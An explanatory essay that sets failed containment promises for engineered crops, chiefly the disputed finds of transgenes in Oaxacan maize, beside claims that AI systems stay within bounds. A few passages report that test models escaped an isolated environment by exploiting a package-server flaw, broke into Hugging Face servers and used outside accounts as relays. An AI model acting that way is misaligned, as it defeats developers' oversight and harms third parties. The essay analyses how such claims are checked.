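# When containment assurances fail: transgene escape and claims that AI systems stay within bounds

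## What a containment assurance says and what would show it false

A containment assurance is a statement by a developer or a public authority that something will stay within a stated boundary. Companies that develop genetically engineered crops have given such assurances since the first outdoor trials in the 1980s, saying that the plants would stay in their field, go only into animal feed, or stay out of a country's native varieties. Several of those assurances failed. In 2000, maize that US regulators had approved only for animal feed and industrial use turned up in human food. In 2001, researchers reported engineered genes in the native maize of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, while a moratorium banned planting engineered maize there.

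AI developers now make statements of the same form about which computers a system can reach, who may use it and for what. Some of these have also failed. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had escaped a closed environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Comparing the two fields raises the questions of how biotechnology's containment promises failed and what people who check AI developers' promises can learn from those failures. Neither question can be answered without knowing what the developer promised, and the wording often leaves that unclear.

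### Some biology and some computing

A transgene is a gene, or a piece of one, that engineers have inserted into an organism's DNA. Once in a plant, it spreads like any other gene. Wind carries maize pollen, and a transgene in that pollen can end up in the seed of any maize plant it fertilises. People also move seed by truck and pass it from one farmer to the next. Biologists call this movement of genes between populations gene flow. *When and Why to Consider Bioconfinement*, a chapter of the US National Academies' 2004 report on confining engineered organisms, notes that it is not unusual for plants 100 or even 1,000 metres away to father 1% or more of the seeds in a population.

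A stray cross produces a hybrid that may leave no descendants. If crossing continues over generations until the gene is a lasting part of the other population, biologists call it introgression. In Mexico the worry is about landraces, the local varieties that farmers maintain by saving and exchanging their own seed. Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2009), in *Transgenes in Mexican maize*, count about 60 landraces and put commercial seed at only a quarter of the maize seed that Mexican farmers plant. So there is no single point at which all the seed could be inspected.

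An ear of maize with a transgene usually looks like any other ear, so laboratories search for the gene with PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. A test finds only the sequence it was designed for. In maize, the usual target is the 35S promoter, a sequence from a plant virus that engineers use to switch on an inserted gene. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues report that 84% of the transgenic maize lines on the market in 2008 contained it, so a laboratory that tests only for 35S can miss the other lines. A later survey of three Mexican states, *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use*, reports more positives for a different marker, the NOS terminator, which engineers place at the end of an inserted gene.

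An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and copying them leaves the original intact. A model alone only turns input into output. It becomes an agent when a developer connects that output to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The agent can then install a program, look at what happened and try something else. Developers test agents in a sandbox, or test environment, which is a closed computer system with few or no connections to the outside. Once a model is on sale, many of its limits are written rules. A use policy sets out who may use the model and for what, and the developer enforces it through contracts, account checks and automatic filters. A system's deployment bounds are the limits its developer states for it, whether technical or written.

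### The parts of an assurance

An outsider can check a containment assurance only if it states what is contained, the boundary, the period covered, how much escape is tolerable, who is responsible for the assurance, and what observation would show it to be false. Real assurances tend to state only some of these, so the reader has to guess the rest.

A US Department of Agriculture rule requires growers to run field trials of certain engineered plants so that "The regulated article will not persist in the environment", in the text reproduced by the legal-reference site CustomsMobile. The accompanying definitions are in the regulations of the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, APHIS (2019). The rule is current law. APHIS began accepting trials under it again in February 2025, after a federal court threw out the 2020 replacement. OpenAI's account of the July incident contains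 an assurance about AI containment: "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment". The one exception let the models install software packages through an internal server.

| Part | Crop sentence | AI sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Thing contained | An engineered organism that is, or may be, a plant pest; a companion clause adds its offspring | The benchmarks and, by implication, the models that take them |
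| Boundary | The trial itself: afterwards nothing living may remain that is likely to sprout in later seasons | The test environment, with one opening for software packages |
| Period | From the end of the trial, with no closing date | None stated |
| Tolerated level | Zero for offspring that could persist; "likely" leaves some room for leftover seed | None stated; "highly" is not a number |
| Person answerable | A "responsible person" who keeps control of the plants and has, or appoints an agent with, a US address | The company, with nobody named |
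| Refuting observation | Unstated; a living descendant in a later season would do | Unstated; a model's connection to anything beyond the package server would do |

The crop column is fuller, as expected of a legal text. OpenAI wrote its sentence after the breach, to explain it, so it is more a description of practice than a promise. But the last row is weak in both columns, and without a stronger entry there, the two sides can argue for years about whether a given find counts.

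The AI sentence is ambiguous in another way. In an update a week later, OpenAI added that the environment "did not provide the models with direct Internet access". That is compatible with everything that happened if it describes how engineers had set the system up, but it would have been wrong as a forecast of where the models could get to. They found a previously unknown flaw in the package server and worked their way to a machine that did have internet access. Likewise, a grower could keep every required distance around a trial plot and still find the gene on neighboring land. Anyone checking an assurance has to ask whether it covers the design or the outcome, since an inspector can fully confirm the design and still learn little about the outcome.

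The tolerated level of escape is easy to leave out, because stating one means admitting that some escape will happen. *Biological and Operational Considerations for Bioconfinement*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2004 report, states that no one method will achieve 100% confinement in the real world. It asks developers to decide early, with the worst case in mind, how much confinement is enough. Ten escaped organisms a year might be no problem for one species and too many for another.

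The National Academies' *Introduction* to the same report describes an early example of a numerical containment standard, the 1976 US safety guidelines for laboratory work on engineered bacteria. One grade of containment required bacteria so weakened that, in laboratory tests, they had only a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving outside. People could dispute whether that was low enough, but they could test whether the bacteria met it. For the next grade up, researchers had to confirm the laboratory result by feeding the bacteria to animals or people.

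### Place, use and population

Many boundaries enclose a place, such as a trial field or a test environment, and checking one is simple in principle because someone can look outside it. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass*, surveyed the area surrounding 162 hectares of herbicide-resistant grass in Oregon and found that pollen had carried the transgene to other plants in all four years.

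Other boundaries limit how something is used. StarLink, the maize that reached human food in 2000, was approved in the US for animal feed and industrial use, but not for human food. A StarLink kernel is the same in a feed trough as in a flour mill, so an inspector can't detect a breach by examining the plant, and someone has to trace where the grain goes. Licensing an AI model only for civilian work raises the same difficulty. A student and a military planner would use the same weights, and whether a given use is within bounds depends on facts about the user that the developer may never learn.

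A boundary can also enclose a population or a jurisdiction. Mexico's moratorium, in force from 1998, was meant to keep engineered genes out of the country's maize landraces and their wild relatives. No physical barrier marks this boundary, and the population inside it changes every season as farmers trade seed. A developer that restricts a model to approved users or certain countries draws a similar boundary around people, and an approved user can share a password about as easily as a farmer can share seed.

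One failure can cross more than one of these lines. StarLink genes also appeared in maize varieties that nobody had engineered to carry them, which the National Academies took as a strong sign of stray pollination. Grain in the wrong supply chain is a breach of use that a recall could in principle end, but a gene in the wrong variety will still be there when its seed is next sown.

### One find against many clean samples

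One confirmed find outside the boundary refutes an assurance that nothing has escaped. Clean samples can't prove the assurance, but they lower the upper limit on how much could have escaped. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues took leaves from 300 plants in each field they surveyed in 2004, which gave them a 95% chance of catching a transgene carried by at least 1% of the plants. If one plant in 200 carried it, the same sample would miss it more than a fifth of the time. Both figures hold only if the laboratory detects every transgene in the leaves it receives.

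Likewise, a single record in AI logs of a model connecting to an outside machine would refute the claim that "it cannot reach the internet". A thousand test runs without such a record show that these connections are rare in similar runs, over the routes the logs cover. They are much weaker evidence about a more capable model or a harder task. Crop developers face a similar problem with the size of their trials. The National Academies pointed out that even the largest trials before commercial release, at up to 100 sites, may be tiny compared with the regions or continents where farmers later grow the crop.

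Most disputes are over the word "confirmed". A trace of foreign DNA in a laboratory can produce a positive result from a plant that has no transgene, so Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues counted a plant from their 2001 collection as positive only after repeated extractions and PCR assays in two laboratories. These standards differ between groups. In *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited*, Agapito-Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues (2017) blame the lack of harmonised methods for the mix of positive and negative findings in studies of Mexican maize. Defenders of an assurance can dispute a positive result and critics a negative one, and sometimes both objections are reasonable.

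A single find can refute an assurance of "none", but that assurance is probably false from the start if the committee is right about confinement methods. An assurance of "fewer than one plant in a thousand" is more likely to be true but harder to test, because a single find doesn't refute it and the checker has to estimate a rate, which takes far more sampling. No find could show wording such as "highly isolated" to be false.

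### Presence, persistence and harm

The claims that a transgene is in a field, that it is staying there, and that it does damage each need their own evidence. A sample with a recorded date and place is enough to show that the transgene is present.

The National Academies explain that, in theory, persistence depends on how the gene affects the plants that carry it. A gene that gives its carriers an advantage should spread even if it arrives only once. A gene with no effect should stay near its initial frequency, although chance can remove it from a small population. A harmful gene dies out after a single arrival but remains if new copies keep arriving. This makes persistence hard to prove, because a gene found twice, some years apart, may have established itself or may keep being reintroduced. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues found transgenic sequences in samples from Oaxaca taken in 2001 and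 2004, and could report only "persistence or re-introduction". A government would want to know which, because cutting off the source would not remove an established gene.

AI systems can also persist outside their bounds. Shutting down a model ends its connections, but a copy of its weights on somebody else's disk remains, as does any outside account it has taken over. In the July incident, OpenAI found that its models had used one such account as a relay and another to store data.

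Harm is a further step. The National Academies define risk as the product of two probabilities:

Risk = P(exposure) × P(harm, given exposure)

On this definition, the movement of a transgene is exposure, and it becomes a risk only if the transgene carries a specific hazard. Developers and critics both tend to skip multiplying hazard by exposure. Asked whether a transgene got out, a developer answers that nobody was hurt, while a critic infers an ecological disaster from a positive PCR test. For checking an assurance, finding the transgene anywhere outside the stated boundary counts as a breach, whether or not harm follows. Even a harmless breach is a reason to doubt the developer's next assurance, because the developer was wrong about where the transgene could go.

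As of 2004, the National Academies committee knew of no significant harm to health or the environment from a failure to confine an engineered organism. Its chapter on operations added that scientists might have become better at detecting transgenes than at interpreting what they find. A failure can still be expensive and disruptive. StarLink made up less than 1% of the US maize crop and caused no proven illness, but the clean-up cost millions of dollars in grain purchases and strained relations with countries that bought American maize.

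## The 2001 report of transgenes in Oaxaca maize

### What Mexico had promised

In 1998 Mexico's agriculture ministry stopped allowing anyone to plant engineered maize. *Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca, Mexico* (Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues, 2005) calls this a de facto moratorium on all releases into the environment. The committee behind it wanted to stop field experiments until the country had solid biosafety rules, according to *El maíz mexicano en manos de las transnacionales (II)* (2013), a history by Ceccam, a Mexican group that studies the countryside. In *Comments on the report*, Acevedo, Aguirre and colleagues, scientists at Mexico's environmental agencies, wrote that the moratorium applied only to experimental planting, because Mexico had no rules yet for commercial planting. On either reading, farmers could not legally grow engineered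 maize.

Mexico treated grain for eating differently. It bought 6.5 million tons of US maize in 2001, and by 2000 about a quarter of the American crop was engineered. *La bioseguridad mexicana* (Foyer and Bonneuil, 2015), a study of Mexican biosafety policy that draws on more than 30 interviews, describes officials letting in more and more of this grain without labels, health checks or any attempt to sort it at the border. US handlers did not separate it either, according to a 2004 draft report by the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, a body that Canada, Mexico and the United States set up alongside their trade agreement. Lim and Chee (2004) circulated a leaked translation of the draft in *Report on Effects of Transgenic Maize in Mexico*.

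Some grain reached villages through Diconsa, a state agency that sells subsidised food in rural shops. According to the draft report, farmers occasionally plant Diconsa grain alongside their own. Heat treatment was meant to stop imported kernels from sprouting, but Inf'OGM, a French group that follows engineered crops, reported that 80 to 90% of the kernels in one set of tests could still germinate.

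The government had promised that nobody would plant engineered maize, but no one had promised to keep live engineered kernels out of the country or to tell shoppers which kernels were engineered. Mexicans wanted to protect their maize landraces, but the moratorium only banned planting, and a farmer could break it unknowingly by sowing a handful of maize from a shop.

### Six cobs and a sample of shop grain

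David Quist, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist there, had meant to record the genetics of Oaxaca's landraces before transgenes arrived, as Mercer and Wainwright (2008) explain in *Gene flow from transgenic maize to landraces in Mexico*. But transgenes were already present when they began.

In *Transgenic DNA Introgressed into Traditional Maize Landraces in Oaxaca, Mexico*, Quist and Chapela (2001) describe taking six whole cobs in October and November 2000 from four fields at two sites in the Sierra Norte, more than 20 kilometres from the main road over the mountains. Each kernel comes from a separate pollination, so they pooled each cob's kernels to test between 150 and 400 pollinations at once. A seventh sample was loose grain from the local Diconsa stores. For comparison, they tested blue maize from the Cuzco Valley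 in Peru and 20 seeds from a 1971 collection in the same Oaxacan mountains, neither of which should have had transgenes, as well as two samples of leftover Monsanto seed from the United States that were known to contain them.

PCR tests for the 35S promoter were positive in four of the six cobs and in the Diconsa grain. The cobs' signals were weak, while the grain's was about as strong as the Monsanto seed's. The Peruvian and 1971 samples tested negative every time. A parallel test for a gene that all maize carries worked normally, so Quist and Chapela attributed the weak signals to a low share of positive kernels rather than a poor reaction. They then sequenced the copied DNA from the four cobs and found it at least 98% identical to the 35S in commercial constructs. Two of the cobs also tested positive for the NOS terminator, and one for *cry1Ab*, a bacterial gene that makes maize toxic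 to certain insects.

Six cobs can show that transgenes are present but are far too few to show how common they are. Quist and Chapela could not even give a percentage for a single cob, because they had pooled the kernels. They said only that their weak signals were compatible with the 3 to 10% of kernels that Mexican government laboratories were then reporting. Mercer and Wainwright put the figure lower, at about 1% of kernels in the four positive cobs. Mantell (2002), writing for the news site SciDev.Net, misreported the result as one *cob* in 100, a rate that a sample of six cobs could not have established.

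### The claim that transgenes had scattered

Finding 35S in a cob does not show where it sits in the plant's DNA, so Quist and Chapela used a variant of the method called inverse PCR to locate it. Ordinary PCR uses two primers, short pieces of DNA that attach at either end of a known stretch, and copies the DNA between them. Inverse PCR is used to copy the unknown DNA on either side of a known stretch. The researcher cuts the plant's DNA with an enzyme and joins the ends of each fragment to form a ring. The primers attach within the known stretch but point away from each other, so copying runs around the ring, through the neighbouring DNA and back to the start. The researcher then sequences the product and looks it up in a database.

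This gave Quist and Chapela eight sequences. Two resembled part of a construct in commercial maize such as Novartis's Bt11, and one of those two came from the shop grain. Others matched ordinary maize DNA, and some matched no recorded sequence. Quist and Chapela concluded that the promoter had entered the landrace genome at many different places, through many separate crosses, and that in some cases the construct seemed to have broken up and "re-assorted". But they cautioned that the rearrangement might have happened when engineers first made the plants, and that PCR favours short fragments, which could have made broken constructs look more common than they were.

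This second claim was the alarming one, because a gene's behaviour depends on its place in the genome. If a promoter could move around the genome and switch on other genes, nobody could predict the effects. In *Has GM Corn 'Invaded' Mexico?*, a news report in *Science*, Mann (2002) quoted Peter Rosset of the advocacy group Food First as saying that such a result, if true, would put every other engineered crop on the market in question. Peggy Lemaux, a Berkeley molecular biologist, told Mann that she had never seen anything like it in ten years of working with transgenic maize.

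Much of the rest of the paper also depended on the second claim. Quist and Chapela wrote that introgression was "relatively common" and that the transgenes were probably passing from one generation to the next, citing the variety of insertion sites. The cobs alone could not show that. A plant with one copy of a transgene passes it to about half its kernels, so a cob with only a few positive kernels probably got the gene from that season's pollen. The pollen might have come from a landrace whose ancestors had carried the gene for years, or equally from a plant that someone had grown that spring from Diconsa maize. Without the inverse PCR results, the paper had little evidence for the word "introgressed" in its title.

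### What the critics attacked

*Nature*, which had published the paper in November 2001, printed two critiques in April 2002. In *Maize transgene results in Mexico are artefacts*, Kaplinsky, Braun, Lisch and colleagues (2002) argued that the supposed reassortment came from a fault in the inverse PCR procedure. Salleh (2002) explains in *The Devil in the Detail* that one of the primers could easily attach in the wrong place. Copying would then start from ordinary maize DNA with no transgene near it, and the researcher would mistake that DNA for the sequence next to the transgene. In the other critique, Matthew Metz of the University of Washington and Johannes Fütterer of ETH Zürich also blamed careless use of inverse PCR.

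A true product of inverse PCR should have a piece of the 35S promoter at its ends, along with the site where the enzyme cut. The critics pointed out that the Oaxaca sequences lacked these features, and that Quist and Chapela had run no negative control for this step. This objection seems close to decisive against the second claim, but it does not apply to the first, because the ordinary PCR used different primers and had clean controls.

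The title that Kaplinsky and colleagues chose suggests that the transgenes themselves were artefacts, although the abstract confines that charge to the insertion sites. In a passage that Mantell quotes, they allowed that farmers might be growing transgenic maize illegally in Mexico, and rejected only the claim that its genes had pervaded the native genome. Metz told Milius, in *Journal disowns transgene report*, that neither he nor most other people would bet against transgenes having entered the landraces. The same week, the Associated Press, in *'Nature' faults study saying lab-altered crop hurt Mexico maize* (2002), quoted him calling the evidence for their presence "dubious". The two remarks are compatible, since Metz could expect transgenes to be present and still think the paper failed to show it.

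Others did attack the first claim. Paul Christou, editor of the journal *Transgenic Research*, wrote that Quist and Chapela had presented no credible evidence for any of their conclusions. He thought the samples had most likely been contaminated, and found it suspicious that some cobs had the 35S promoter without the NOS terminator. The missing terminator was weak grounds for suspicion, because the most widely planted engineered maize of the time, Monsanto's MON810, has 35S and lacks NOS. Contamination was a more reasonable concern. Marilyn Warburton, a molecular biologist at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center near Mexico City, told Mann that because of this risk a careful laboratory confirms a positive PCR result by another method. Quist and Chapela had repeated their PCR but had not reported a second method. Their Peruvian and 1971 samples tested negative, which counts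 against widespread 35S contamination in the laboratory. But two negatives cannot rule out an occasional stray molecule, which would be expected to produce a weak signal.

### The reply and the new data

In a reply published alongside the critiques, Quist and Chapela conceded that two of their inverse PCR sequences might be artefacts. They defended the rest, citing four papers to show that transgenes can fragment. Critics answered that those papers describe fragmentation when a transgene is first inserted into a plant, not in later generations. Paul Gepts, a plant geneticist at the University of California, Davis, told Salleh that the data were consistent with fragmentation during insertion but did not demonstrate it. He said the claim that transgenes had broken up further in the landraces was so novel that it needed much more evidence. He added that the idea of unstable transgenes deserved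 study because nobody had tested it systematically.

They supported the first claim with a new dot-blot test of the same samples. In a dot blot, the researcher fixes DNA to a membrane and adds a labelled probe that sticks only to the sequence in question. The test doesn't copy the DNA first, so a few stray molecules are much less likely to give a signal. This was the second method Warburton had asked for. Kaplinsky told Milius that the new experiments, if properly controlled, strengthened the case that transgenes had entered the maize.

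Quist and Chapela's dot blot strengthened the claim that was already the better supported of the two, but a dot blot cannot show that the sequence is part of the plant's own genome. To test that, one of *Nature*'s referees had asked for a fuller DNA blot, in which the researcher first sorts the cut DNA by size and can then see whether the transgene is attached to fragments of maize DNA.

### Nature's note

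*Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, published a note online with the exchange on 4 April 2002, which also appears at the end of the critique by Kaplinsky and colleagues. He wrote that Quist and Chapela had agreed to seek data that might prove "beyond reasonable doubt" that transgenes had become integrated into the maize genome. They had obtained some, but they and a referee disagreed about whether it helped much. The journal had therefore decided that the available evidence was "not sufficient to justify the publication of the original paper". Because Quist and Chapela stood by their conclusions, *Nature* would publish the criticisms, the reply and the new data, and let readers judge.

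*Nature* withdrew its support for the paper but did not retract it. In June the editor wrote that neither the authors nor *Nature* had formally retracted it. GMWatch's *Conflicts around a study of Mexican crops* (2002) reproduces his comment. GMWatch campaigns against engineered crops, and its own commentary is hostile to *Nature*. Many people still called the withdrawal a retraction. In GMWatch's transcript of a BBC *Newsnight* interview, Campbell himself answers yes when asked whether he still felt it necessary to retract.

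One of the three referees had said that the data could not support any of the conclusions and wanted a retraction unless the authors supplied better tests. The other two accepted some criticisms of the inverse PCR as legitimate but said that nobody had refuted the main finding, that transgenic maize was growing in Mexico and crossing with local varieties. Campbell told *Newsnight* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed the first part of the paper. Yet in his June comment he called the paper's "principal conclusion" unsustainable on the reported evidence. He and two of his referees evidently meant different things by the main conclusion. The note set integration as the standard of proof, and the paper did not meet it. Readers would have learned more from a note that endorsed the detection of transgenic DNA and withdrew support only for the rest.

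### The government's own tests

Chapela told Mexico's National Institute of Ecology and its national biodiversity commission about the find in May 2001, while *Nature* was still reviewing the paper. Within days, the institute's biosafety officer was collecting maize in Oaxaca. According to Mann, the two agencies sampled 20 locations there and two in neighbouring Puebla, and divided the material between two public laboratories that worked independently.

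Both laboratories found the 35S promoter in some of the samples, but the published figures are hard to compare. Quist and Chapela cited government press releases that gave a figure of 3 to 10% of kernels. Foyer and Bonneuil report that officials at a conference in late November 2001 announced positives in 95% of localities and 7.6% of tests. In January 2002 the figure was about 12% of plants, and a scientific adviser at the institute told Mann that in some areas up to 35.8% of the grain contained foreign sequences. These percentages are based on different units, so they need not contradict one another, but outsiders could not tell whether they did without a full account of the methods.

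No such account passed peer review. *Nature*'s referees rejected the government scientists' paper in September 2002, mainly over its methods. Elena Alvarez-Buylla, a biologist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico who had appeared with Chapela at a press conference on the results, had already warned that they were preliminary and relied only on PCR. A third agency, the government's biosafety commission, later confirmed transgenic DNA in Oaxacan maize from 2000 and 2001, but that work was not published in a journal either. The leaked 2004 draft described the government's information as vague, but its next sentence stated that the transgenes were present "without a doubt".

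The government's tests are better evidence than their publication record suggests. The government had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure of its own moratorium, and it used its own collectors and different laboratories. But everyone relied on PCR, so a weakness in the method could have misled them all in the same way.

Sceptics could cite negative tests. The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center had found no transgenes in its seed collection by late February 2002, and spiked's *Lost in the maize* (2002) mentions tests of 152 Mexican varieties that also found none. But a seed bank is a poor place to look for transgenes that arrived recently. Quist and Chapela had taken their 1971 control from the same bank because it ought to be free of them. The centre's director told Mann that transgenic maize in Mexico was "still hypothetical", but also that some would very likely end up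 growing there.

### Interests and the charge of a campaign

Several of the people in this dispute had already fought over a five-year, $25 million research contract that Berkeley's Department of Plant and Microbial Biology signed in 1998 with Novartis, whose agricultural business later became part of Syngenta. Chapela, who worked in a different department, testified against the deal at a government hearing, and Metz wrote to *Nature* in its defence, according to GMWatch's *Mexican Maize Madness*. Metz had been a graduate student in the department that Novartis funded, and Kaplinsky still was one. In a letter to *Nature*, a group of scientists argued that these ties compromised the critics.

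Metz replied that the company's institute had funded only a sixth of his time at Berkeley, and that he and Fütterer now had only public funding. Kaplinsky said that industry provided less than a quarter of his laboratory's budget and that two of his co-authors received no industry money. He also pointed out that Chapela sat on the board of an advocacy group opposed to engineered organisms. Both the original paper and Kaplinsky's critique state that their authors had no competing financial interests. A reader can reasonably suspect all of them of wanting a particular answer, but the marks are missing from the inverse PCR sequences regardless of who funded the critics, and Quist and Chapela conceded part of the point.

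There is good evidence of concerted hostility to Quist and Chapela's paper, but weaker evidence that companies organised it. AgBioWorld, a network of scientists who favour engineered crops, began attacking the paper soon after publication, and *Nature* received hostile letters. Mann reported that anonymous e-mails accusing Quist and Chapela of conflicts of interest and other misdeeds were circulating widely. GMWatch's *The Maize Gene War* quotes a suggestion that Berkeley should be asked to end Chapela's position. In February 2002, 144 civil-society groups accused the biotechnology industry of trying to silence dissenting scientists. But nobody had traced the e-mails, and Campbell denied bowing to industry pressure. At least four groups of researchers from three universities had also sent technical criticisms by December, and academics with a real objection would have done so without any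 campaign.

Chapela accused a Mexican official as well as industry. He told Foyer and Bonneuil in 2004 that the head of the Mexican government's biosafety commission had pressured and intimidated him to keep the paper from being published, a claim that rests on his own account.

### The claim that mattered for the moratorium

The first claim alone was enough to show a breach. Pollen comes from a growing plant, so a single transgenic kernel on a Sierra Norte cob would mean that engineered maize, or a descendant of it, had flowered close enough to pollinate a landrace field. Quist and Chapela left open whether farmers had sown it during the moratorium or the genes had survived from before 1998. Either was possible regardless of the promoter's position in the genome.

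Quist and Chapela published the two claims together with too little support, which made their report easy to criticize. The criticism was fair, but much of the public thought it discredited the whole report. *spiked* told its readers that microbiologists had widely condemned all of the paper's claims, including the evidence of cross-pollination. This confusion helps a developer or ministry whose assurance is in doubt, because it can avoid answering the simpler finding. Quist and Chapela are mostly to blame for the confusion, since they could have published the detection alone, supported by a second test. The critics' choice of title and a note from *Nature* that did not distinguish between the claims also contributed.

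The evidence available by mid-2002 made it likely that Oaxaca's landraces contained transgenes. It left open whether the transgenes had introgressed, and it did not support the claim that they had scattered through the genome. Their presence was disputed again after a much larger survey in 2003 and 2004 found none in the same mountains, though a reanalysis in 2009 reported them again. By 2004, before biologists had agreed, Diconsa had apparently stopped buying imported maize because of the trouble in Oaxaca, according to Acevedo and colleagues.

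## Why surveys of the same Oaxaca villages disagreed

In the autumns of 2003 and 2004, Sol Ortiz-García of Mexico's National Institute of Ecology led a team to the Sierra Juárez, the mountains where Quist and Chapela had reported transgenes. They collected maize from 870 plants in 125 fields around 18 localities, most of them villages, and sent 153,746 seeds to commercial laboratories. They reported that no sample tested positive. Four years later, Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues reported transgenes in two of the same villages, in leaves picked in 2004.

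These results are much less incompatible than they look once we calculate how many independent chances each team had of finding a transgene.

### A survey with no positives

Ortiz-García and colleagues had the laboratories look for both the 35S promoter and the NOS terminator, because every commercial transgenic maize had at least one of them. In 2003 they took four or five cobs from each field and sent all the seed to Genetic ID, a testing company in Iowa. In 2004 they took about ten cobs per field, half of them from plants that looked weak, because they thought the offspring of American maize would grow poorly in the mountains. Genetic ID tested a third of each village's seed, a second company called GeneScan tested another third, and the institute kept the rest.

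Both companies grind seeds together and test the flour. According to the paper, they can reliably detect one transgenic seed in 10,000, and the largest batch in the survey held 5,630 seeds.

The team concluded that transgenic seeds were "absent or extremely rare" in the sampled fields, and warned readers not to extend this to other regions or earlier years. They assumed that transgenes had been there before and suggested that, for example, farmers might have stopped sowing grain bought from shops after a government information campaign, or plants grown from imported grain might have grown poorly. Marris (2005), in *Four years on, no transgenes found in Mexican maize*, quoted Chapela as saying it was "naive" to believe that an education programme could have such an effect. The news story's title extends a result from 18 localities to the whole country.

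### The chance of missing everything

Suppose that a share q of all the seeds in the area is transgenic. A seed picked at random is then free of transgenes with probability 1 − q, and n seeds picked independently are all free of them with probability

P(no positives) = (1 − q)^n

If one seed in 10,000 had been transgenic, the probability of finding none among the 50,126 seeds surveyed in 2003 would have been 0.9999^50,126, or 0.00665. For the 103,620 seeds surveyed in 2004, it would have been about 0.00003.

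Setting the formula's probability of finding no transgenic seeds to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 103,620 seeds, the limit is 0.003%. If transgenic seeds had been more common than that, the 2004 sample would have had a better than 95% chance of including one. The same calculation works for any rare event, such as a forbidden connection in an AI system's logs.

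All of this assumes that each seed is an independent draw, that each draw has the same chance of being transgenic, and that the laboratory detects every transgenic seed. Critics later disputed all three assumptions.

### Seeds or plants

Kernels from the same cob are not independent samples, because they share a mother plant and much of their pollen comes from nearby plants. Testing 200 kernels from one cob therefore gives less information about a village than testing one kernel from each of 200 cobs.

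Ortiz-García and colleagues knew this and repeated the calculation with the plant as the unit. The 870 plants from both years give 1 − 0.05^(1/870), or 0.34%, as the highest share of cobs with any transgenic seed that the survey could plausibly have missed. The paper reports 0.32%, which matches a total of 929 plants. The difference apparently arises because the 2004 plants in its village-by-village table add up to 765, not the printed total of 706. The team thought this method far too conservative, since many plants pollinate one cob, and judged the true limit to be nearer 0.01%. Even so, the plant-based limit is more than a hundred times the seed-based one, although both come from the same cobs and laboratory results.

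Cleveland, Soleri and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting (trans)gene flow to landraces in centers of crop origin*, proposed a unit between the two. They converted each sample into an effective population size, which is roughly the number of unrelated seeds that would represent the population equally well. For n seeds from m plants, the formula is

Ne = n / [(n − 1)/4m + 1]

Ne never exceeds 4m, so each cob counts as at most four independent seeds, however many are taken from it. In Santiago Comaltepec, the team had 4,320 seeds from at least 21 plants, which gives an Ne of 82.

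In Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues' *Reply to Cleveland et al.* (2005), the team accepted the formula and used it to recalculate the 2004 limits.

| What counts as one observation | Number in 2004 | Upper limit, multiplying the villages' probabilities | Upper limit, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seed | 103,620 | 0.003% | 0.022% |
| An effectively independent seed | about 2,970 | 0.10% | 0.78% |
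| A plant | 765 | 0.39% | 2.97% |

The last two columns come from an argument over whether to pool the villages. Cleveland and colleagues refused to because nobody knew how closely related the villages' maize was. They calculated a separate limit for each village, ranging from about 1% to 4%, and estimated that the survey could have missed more than two million transgenic plants in the district. Ortiz-García and colleagues replied that this was a "self-evident statistical truth" that they had never disputed. Ortiz-García's group multiplied the villages' probabilities together, then tried Fisher's test, a more cautious way to combine separate results.

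The reply is more convincing on pooling, since sixteen villages without a positive result are better evidence about the area than one. But Fisher's test doesn't really answer the objection. It also assumes that the separate results are independent, so it only adds a safety margin.

Cleveland and colleagues also thought the mountains were a poor place to look for transgenes. The Sierra Juárez has only 3.5% of Oaxaca's landrace area, and transgenic plants would have a better chance in the central valleys, where farmers grow maize all year round, some of it under irrigation. Ortiz-García and colleagues replied that they had set out to check an earlier report in the place it came from and had never claimed to describe the whole state. This is a good defence of the survey, but it doesn't justify citing the survey in policy arguments, which Cleveland and colleagues complained people were already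 doing.

The effective-size formula also shows how to do such a survey more cheaply. Cleveland and colleagues calculated that detecting a transgene at a frequency of one in a thousand, when each carrier has a single copy, would take either 600,000 seeds from 1,500 cobs or 9,000 seeds from 4,500 cobs. Visiting more fields is expensive, but testing more kernels from the same cob soon adds almost no information.

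### The positives from 2001 and 2004

Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues worked with three collections. The first appears to be the one behind the Mexican government's 2001 announcements. It came from 23 localities, including a seed market and a Diconsa shop, with one household sampled in each village. Ortiz-García, who later led the survey that found no transgenes, divided the seeds between laboratories in Mexico City and Irapuato. Neither laboratory knew where any sample came from.

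In the first round, both laboratories found the 35S promoter in at least one seedling from each of ten localities. The tests had used up the tissue, so the laboratories sowed more seeds from the same cobs. This time they counted a plantlet as positive only if it tested positive repeatedly in both laboratories. Of 1,867 plantlets, 21 (1.1%) met this standard, and they came from just three localities.

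The Mexico City laboratory then tested ten of these plants with a Southern blot, the fuller DNA blot that one of *Nature*'s referees had wanted from Quist and Chapela. Eight were positive, and one of the other two had yielded only half the usual amount of DNA.

The 2002 collection had no positives in 682 cobs from nine localities. The nine did not include any of the three confirmed localities, so the result is little evidence of whether the transgenes had lasted there. Two of the nine had tested positive in the first round of 2001 but not in the second. That fits a suggestion by Snow (2009), in *Unwanted Transgenes Re-Discovered in Oaxacan Maize*, that the unconfirmed results might have been false positives.

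In 2004 the team returned to two of the three confirmed localities, Santa María Jaltianguis and Santiago Xiacui. They sampled 30 of the roughly 50 fields in each, picked 300 leaves per field and tested them in batches of 50. Eight fields in Jaltianguis and three in Xiacui tested positive, 11 of the 60 sampled. None of the farmers said their seed had come from outside, so the team thought the transgenes had more likely persisted than been reintroduced.

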